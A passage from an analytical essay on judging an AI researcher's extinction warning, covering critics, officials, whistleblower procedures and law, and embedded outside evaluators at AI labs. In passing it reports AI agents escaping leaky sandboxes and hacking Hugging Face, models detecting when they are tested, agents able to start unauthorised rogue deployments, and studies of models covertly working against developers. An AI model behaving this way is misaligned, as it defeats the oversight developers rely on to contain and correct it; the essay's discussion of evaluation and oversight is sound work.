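Sympathetic coverage sometimes made the support sound stronger than it was. Stanciuc calls Hubinger "a serving executive", although Hubinger leads a research team. Hubinger had written that the risk from present models is low and that he was worried about a later superintelligence, but someone who heard only "more than 10%" could easily have thought he meant products already on sale.

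In another departure, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's former job makes him a better witness than Coxon on whether OpenAI's safety reports can be trusted, but it gives him no special ability to predict extinction.

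### Arguments against the forecast

Marcus makes the most careful case against Coxon's prediction. He argues that people at AI companies know how to build models but not necessarily how the rest of the world works. He says that even if a machine were more intelligent than any human and had a motive to kill everyone, someone would still have to explain how it could wipe out a species of billions. He says he has never seen a worried researcher explain this well, and that these researchers seem to know nothing about how wars work. But he takes other dangers seriously, including cyberattacks and disinformation.

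Hamiel, who writes about the risks of new technology, also advises asking anyone who predicts extinction to describe the scenario, because "the details matter". He cites a report in which the research organisation RAND could not show that AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction in any of its scenarios, but could not rule it out. The Daily Wire objected that hacking a website is very different from attacking a nuclear power plant, whose control systems are physically separate from the internet.

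Asking for a mechanism is reasonable. Other physicists could settle Edward Teller's fear of igniting the atmosphere because he had named a reaction whose energy they could calculate. Coxon named nothing comparable, so his critics had no calculation to check. His defenders can reply that a beginner knows a chess champion will win without knowing which moves the champion will play. This is a fair answer to the claim that people would easily outwit a superintelligence, but those who share Coxon's worry still have to explain why an AI would come into conflict with people and how everyone would die.

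The lack of a detailed scenario is a reason to doubt a high probability, but it doesn't justify a probability near zero. Critics can also be too confident about the barriers they name. In about 2010, the Stuxnet worm damaged machines at an Iranian uranium plant whose control systems had no internet connection. That attack was very far from killing millions of people, but it shows that keeping systems off the internet doesn't fully protect them.

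The two sides also disagree about whether recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones and progress speeds up, is already happening. Hamiel says there is no evidence of it today. Hubinger wrote that it was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought that systems in the next few years would increasingly drive their own development. Hubinger and Pachocki both work for companies that benefit when people believe AI is improving quickly. Outside auditors could check their claims by recording how much of the research AI does and how much faster new models arrive as a result.

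Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the methods behind modern AI, challenged the evidence from the summer's incidents. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that OpenAI's agents had done exactly what people asked and had got out because their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable".

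If LeCun is right, the hack is weak evidence that AI systems develop hostile goals of their own, but it still supports Coxon's other charge, that the companies are not acting responsibly. A company that cannot build a secure sandbox for today's agents is poorly prepared to contain more capable ones. LeCun said that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, so he and Coxon agree on more than the headlines suggested.

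LeCun also has a commercial interest. His company, AMI Labs, is developing a different kind of AI for industry (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He would gain if customers decided that his competitors were careless and their fears exaggerated. But security specialists can inspect the design of a sandbox, so nobody has to rely on his word.

### How officials responded

On 10 September Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, told a conference that it was "easy to get caught up in this sort of doom loop". Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026) reports that he grouped human extinction with mass unemployment and "fear of data centers", and said these fears had come together in "one well-written tweet". His account explains why the tweet was popular but gives no reason to think it was wrong.

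Michael's one argument was that the free market, cooperation between companies and engagement with government could limit the harm. But Coxon had blamed competition for the danger, so to answer him, Michael would have had to explain why the market would make companies more careful when Coxon had seen it push them to hurry.

Michael was not a neutral judge, because he leads the Pentagon's effort to adopt AI faster. He had also helped lead negotiations with Anthropic that collapsed earlier in 2026. Anthropic wanted extra safeguards on military use of its models. The Pentagon refused, declared the company a threat to the US supply chain, and was soon fighting it in court. This dispute might have biased Michael against Anthropic researchers, but it might equally have led him to welcome Coxon's accusation that Anthropic was reckless. His wish for rapid adoption is the clearer reason to discount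 his reassurance.

Reporters asked President Trump the same day whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). He was worried about losing to China, and put the American lead at about a year. Four days later he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The race with China may be a reason to accept some danger, but it isn't evidence that there is no danger. Trump's worry about China also supports one of Coxon's premises, that fear of competitors keeps everyone from stopping.

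Members of Congress were more receptive. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. The political response was bipartisan, as Lichtenberg says, but uneven. By a count in The Daily Wire, only three of the 22 governors and members of Congress who responded to Coxon's post with calls to regulate AI were Republicans. That imbalance could make the warning somewhat less credible to Republican voters, much as the journal Nature lost the trust of Trump's supporters by endorsing his opponent.

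### Insults and diagnoses

Many of the critics who made arguments also insulted their opponents. Hamiel wrote that Coxon had been "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory". The Daily Wire described Anthropic's staff as "neurotic and self-important". Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* mocked him in its headline, then reported in its first paragraph that he did not stand to profit if Anthropic's value rose.

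None of these labels came with evidence that the researchers had a mental condition, or that such a condition is linked to mistakes about technology. Dismissing such researchers as "too worked up" or "neurodivergent" would require both. Hamiel also offered an explanation that doesn't assume psychosis, which is that worried people live in bubbles where they hear the same stories repeatedly. This criticism is more useful because it gives listeners a reason to give colleagues who share a social circle less weight than the same number of independent witnesses.

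LeCun went furthest, calling Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "completely deluded" and later "crazy". He also blamed the effective altruism movement for "paranoia" among AI company staff that led to bad decisions. "Apparently people are having mental issues," he said. Forlini adds that the Financial Times had found staff at three leading AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute who had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress. On that account, they were distressed because they already believed their work could cause serious harm, so the distress cannot explain the belief.

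Coxon had also complained of paranoia, telling Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead. If fear distorts decisions at these companies, it may make them build AI faster as well as warn about it. LeCun would need to show which effect is stronger before using paranoia as a reason to relax.

In November LeCun made a different accusation, writing that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models and "he would stay in control". Amodei had warned Congress in 2023 that once a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can monitor how the model is used or take it back. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, reports that Anthropic says it never sought a ban on open models.

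LeCun's accusations that Amodei is deluded and that he hypes a danger to gain power are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Amodei believes his warnings and the second that he knows the danger is smaller than he claims. Amodei might both believe in the danger and exaggerate it, but LeCun would need separate evidence for each charge. Even if both charges were true, they would not refute the claim that nobody can recall a model after its release.

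### Checking the factual attacks

Some criticisms of Coxon were factual claims that people could check. The Daily Wire called him an "entry-level employee" who had only just arrived. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, which is relevant to how much he knew about the company. But the same article mentions his years at OpenAI, which are evidence against calling him entry-level. Marcus also saw false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and suspected that they came from an inaccurate AI-written profile.

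Others called Coxon a political operative. The Daily Wire relied on a report that his photograph appeared on the website of Newspeak, a British organisation which it describes as specialising in influence campaigns. The photograph suggests some connection with Newspeak, but it doesn't show what he did there, let alone that Anthropic "deployed" him, as the article speculates. Marcus said that a thread portraying Coxon as a Democratic operative had no real evidence. Even if Coxon were a committed Democrat, he could still have described his colleagues' beliefs accurately.

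The researcher Parker Thayer offered a more elaborate theory. He noticed that officers of three groups campaigning for AI regulation had shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes. All three groups, or their affiliates, had received grants linked to Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has also invested in Anthropic. Thayer asked what the odds were. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, replied that someone had been preparing "this psy op" for a long time (Ough, 2026, *Welcome to the AI doom wars*).

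There may be a good chance that the first three groups to share such a post have all received money from Tallinn's network. If 70% of the groups likely to share it have, that chance is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The 70% is invented, but Tallinn is a major donor in a small field, and people who campaign about AI are the most likely to share a warning about it quickly. The groups' speed might still mean that somebody told them in advance. Coxon had clearly prepared the announcement, since The Wall Street Journal had an exclusive story ready. His preparation shows that he wanted a large audience, as honest people with something important to say also do.

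The most serious charge against Coxon concerns his honesty. Bret Baier of Fox News asked him whether he had coordinated his resignation with any third party, and he said no. On 24 September Pirate Wires, an online publication, cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm that represents prominent AI safety advocates, was booking his interviews. One source said the firm had also booked Nate Soares, a well-known advocate, for interviews timed to overlap with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the claims to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. In *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help*, Smith (2026) treated the firm's involvement as established.

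Whether Coxon lied depends largely on when the firm became involved. If he turned to the firm after his post spread and he received many interview requests, he could truthfully deny having coordinated the resignation. If the firm was arranging interviews around his announcement before he made it, his denial would be hard to believe unless he didn't know about the plan. Television producers know who contacted them and when, so their emails could settle the matter better than anonymous sources.

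If the report is true and Coxon knowingly misled Fox's viewers, listeners should give less weight to whatever rests on his word alone, such as his account of why he left. His claim about what AI researchers believe would lose much less credibility, because Hubinger, Marks and Benton confirmed it under their own names. The risk from future AI systems would be the same. Using a public relations firm is not in itself a sign of dishonesty, and the companies he criticised have professional publicists too.

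### Where listeners believed him too little and too much

Marcus complained that journalists rarely separate what Coxon was in a position to know from what was outside his expertise. Four of Coxon's claims differ considerably in how well placed he was to judge them.

| Coxon's claim | How well placed he was to know | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues believe AI could kill everyone | Very well, for the people he worked with | Named colleagues agreed |
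| Models notice when people test them | Very well | Other experts report the same |
| Competition will make companies cut corners | Partly, from inside two competitors | He had not seen Anthropic do it |
| AI could kill everyone by 2030 | Not much better than other AI researchers | Experts disagree widely |

People who called the whole episode a "psy op" gave too little weight to what the researcher said about his colleagues. Someone who has spent three years at two companies is a good witness to what people there say to one another, even if he isn't senior. Marcus's only reservation was the sensible one that the belief is presumably not universal.

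Some of Coxon's supporters made the opposite mistake and treated his forecast as a report of something he had seen. A pretraining researcher knows how quickly models are improving, which is useful but only part of what such a forecast requires. Television interviewers asked him about human survival, a question on which his opinion had little more authority than that of thousands of other researchers.

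Calling Coxon a whistleblower added to the confusion. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic's share sale must be paused until someone could investigate "the claims of the whistleblower". But Coxon feared that Anthropic would cut corners under pressure. He had not accused it of doing so already, and an investigator cannot look for evidence of something that has not happened.

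An investigator could have followed up his remark that models detect when people are testing them. Outside researchers with access to the models could measure how often this happens, which would help people judge how much to rely on the companies' own safety results.

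## How can institutions judge the warning and not the person?

An institution can sensibly act on a warning that it thinks is probably wrong. Whether it should depends on what the action costs and how much harm it might prevent. Acting pays when:

chance of harm > cost of acting ÷ (loss × share of the loss that acting prevents)

Suppose a company can pause a project for $2 million, and the pause would prevent half of the $1,000 million loss from an accident. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 2 ÷ (1,000 × 0.5), or 0.4%. In the earlier example, an engineer's warning raised that chance from 5% to 13.6%, or to only 5.9% if a critic proved that her temperament made her prone to false alarms. Both figures are far above 0.4%, so the company should pause regardless of what it thinks of her temperament. The initial 5% was also above the threshold, so the company should have paused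 before she said anything.

Checking usually costs less than stopping, so a smaller chance of danger is enough to justify it. Suppose an inspection costs $100,000 and always gives the right answer. If it finds a danger, the company spends $2 million on the pause and saves $500 million, a gain of $498 million. The inspection is worth its cost when the chance of danger exceeds 0.1 ÷ 498, or about 0.02%. If it catches only 80% of real dangers and wrongly flags 5% of safe projects, the threshold rises to about 0.05%, which is still an eighth of the threshold for pausing.

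One objection is that this rule will make a company pause for many false alarms. When the probability is exactly 0.4%, 249 of every 250 pauses are unnecessary. The company spends $500 million on the 250 pauses and saves $500 million, so it breaks even, but its staff may stop cooperating long before the 250th. If a pause prevents only a quarter of the loss because staff are reluctant, the threshold doubles to 0.8%. The rule also fails if the probabilities are wrong. A company whose engineers routinely overstate risks tenfold will waste most of the money it spends on pauses, which is a good reason to keep a record of past warnings and how they turned out.

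A warner can also invent a vast loss. If the claimed damage were a million times greater, the threshold would fall to 0.0000004%, and almost any story would seem to justify a pause. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed robber who promises an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet. Someone other than the warner should therefore estimate the loss, and the warner should have to describe how it would happen. Drastic action can also cause large losses, and if stopping cost $100 million, the threshold would rise to 20%. But a huge claimed loss is not in itself a sign of trickery. Even the sceptics in the eight-week debate about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%, far higher than the odds in the mugger's story.

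### Giving dissent a procedure

To use the formula, someone has to work out a probability from the evidence. Several industries have procedures for doing this without first deciding what sort of person raised the alarm.

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an employee who disagrees with a safety decision can file a written objection called a Differing Professional Opinion. A manager then appoints a review panel, usually of three people, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the seats. The panel writes a report, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal to the top of the agency. Starting from a document helps because, in the experiment with autistic speakers, the bad first impressions almost disappeared when people read a transcript. The panel also has to answer the written argument, which makes it harder for the discussion to drift towards the employee's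 work record.

The process guarantees dissenters an answer, but often not the one they wanted. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. He wanted the reactors shut until the owner showed that they could withstand the shaking. The panel rejected his case in 2014, and so did the official who heard his appeal. No severe earthquake has hit the plant since, so its safe operation is little evidence of who was right. The NRC did release the documents, which let outside engineers read both arguments. But surveys of the agency's staff have found that some employees doubt the process works or fear that using it will damage their careers.

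NASA separated safety decisions from budget decisions after losing the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003, foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers cancelled the request, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people aboard. The official investigation found that the engineers had been expected to prove the situation unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had been before the Challenger launch. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, that would control safety requirements and any exceptions to them and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

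NASA's current system gives its engineering, safety and medical authorities a line of command separate from the project's. When people disagree, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, where they differ and what each recommends. They then present this to the next level of management, and if necessary up to NASA's administrator.

That arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that a crew with a damaged shuttle could wait at the space station for rescue. Discovery flew safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin right, just as the safe flights before Challenger didn't prove that its seals worked. Still, he knew exactly what the objection was and gave a reason for accepting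 the risk, whereas in 2003 the engineers' worries had never properly reached NASA's leaders. Nancy Leveson's group at MIT, which modelled the new authority in 2005, warned that a long run of successes could make the authority's work seem unnecessary and gradually reduce its influence.

In aviation, people can report safety problems they may have caused themselves. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA's analysts know who sent a report and can call with questions, but they remove identifying details before sharing it. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations don't qualify.

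This design lets someone question the reporter, which is the main advantage of a named complaint, without exposing the reporter to the employer. It also lets analysts look for the same hazard in many reports, so no single pilot's credibility matters much. But because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports can't show how common a hazard is, and nobody can be sure how many accidents the system has prevented.

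A good reporting system is also useless if nobody acts on patterns in the reports. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other around the airport 15,214 times in roughly the previous three years. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA already had this evidence in its data, so it did not need to decide whether any worried pilot was reliable.

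### From silence agreements to the "Right to Warn"

AI companies had few procedures for judging a warning separately from the person who raised it when their employees began to worry in public, and OpenAI's contracts discouraged former staff from speaking at all. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that departing staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or they risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was silent because of the agreement or because there was nothing to report. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to the shares. The company said it had never taken anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from the promise.

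The "Right to Warn" letter followed in June 2024, signed by 13 people, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of them stayed anonymous. They asked companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from punishing people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

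The last request was the most contentious, because employees would decide for themselves when the other channels had failed, and might release trade secrets or information useful to attackers. The letter's signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. If an independent body could receive the secrets and judge the warning, employees would have much less need to publish those secrets.

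### What the law protects now

Legislators have since taken up parts of the letter. The table compares two sets of rules in force with a bill that Congress has not passed.

| Law | Who can use it | Protected subject | Lawful but dangerous conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or breaches of SB 53 | Yes, if catastrophic |
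| EU rules, covering AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Mostly no |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill from May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, and neglected dangers | Yes |

SB 53 covers developers of the largest AI models. To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's own rules. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, for example if a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The employee can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority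 or a manager, but the law does not protect employees for telling a newspaper. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to whoever used it.

Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company, which holds the personnel files, must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. But the law protects only a narrow group of employees. Jacob Coxon worked on training models, not on managing their risks, and published his warning on X, so SB 53 would probably not have protected him if he had stayed in his job. Other California law protects employees more broadly, but mainly when they report illegal conduct.

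The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on large models, opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. People can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through it. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers unlawful acts and acts that defeat the purpose of the rules, so an employee who thinks a lawful product is too dangerous may fall outside it. This gap is smaller for the most powerful models, because the AI Act requires their makers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and failing to do so is a breach.

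The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have not acted in time or the danger is imminent. Its preamble says that a reporter's motives should be irrelevant to whether they get protection. An employee with reasonable grounds therefore has the same rights even if they report out of bitterness. It is less clear how much those rights help someone in San Francisco, since they depend on the national laws of EU countries.

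The American bill comes closest to what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted. It would protect people who tell regulators, Congress or their managers that a company has failed to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law. It separately covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, almost exactly the problem William Saunders described to the Senate. A punished employee could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, and an employment contract could not waive those rights. Employers may object that "substantial and specific" will invite disputes over speculative forecasts. The standard would be hard to apply to Coxon's prediction of extinction by 2030 but easy to apply to a failed test that managers ignored.

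### Letting outsiders look

Legal protection can bring out more warnings, but the listener still has to work out which are right. Giving outsiders access helps because they can look at the evidence the insider saw. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, explains why testing a finished model is not enough. The agents that hacked Hugging Face caused trouble much earlier in development, so a test shortly before release would have come too late.

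Early in 2026 the evaluator METR examined AI agents inside four companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning AI systems running without the company's permission, but could not have made those deployments very hard to shut down. Before outside evaluators had such access, the public would have had to rely on an employee or the company for a claim like that.

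On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove material in categories defined beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

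The lack of a veto matters because a report of no problems is less reassuring when a company can quietly block bad reports. Silence from insiders is also less reassuring when they are afraid to speak. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had a veto under older terms. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything from their review, but the review relied solely on the company's own internal report.

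Evaluators can accept a company's conclusion while rejecting parts of its argument. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misbehaviour by its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the models it considered was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

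Access can also reveal differences between a company's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's private version described an overall speedup of more than two as plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. Most of the METR team later judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times.

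Readers had to take much of that estimate on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible concern for a company worried about a race, but it would be equally convenient for one that wants to keep its lead. METR was free to describe its conclusions about risk and to say where the missing evidence had mattered, so readers can see how much they are taking on METR's word. They still can't check whether METR read the evidence correctly.

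Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, had argued in September that, for this reason, evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could judge for themselves what the findings meant. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that publication would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

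### OpenAI's narrower agreements

In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. The terms they have described are narrower than what Altman promised.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | What employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or other proof |
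| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with a six-person team. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's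 board will get the full report. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because the incidents that prompted these agreements happened during testing, not after a public release.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rule that bears most directly on how far to believe an insider: Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Checking what employees say is sensible, since they can be wrong. But if an engineer describes a problem that left no records, the company she is criticising decides whether the public hears about it. Apollo can at least announce that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can request removals only to protect confidential information, not because a finding is unfavourable.

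Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem in confidence would be unwise to start with Apollo. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

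Evaluators have interests and friendships too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These are good reasons to want evaluators with different backgrounds and a legal right of access, but they don't show that METR's findings are wrong. Anthropic compared the arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee, but a bank can't remove its examiners because their authority comes from the government. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
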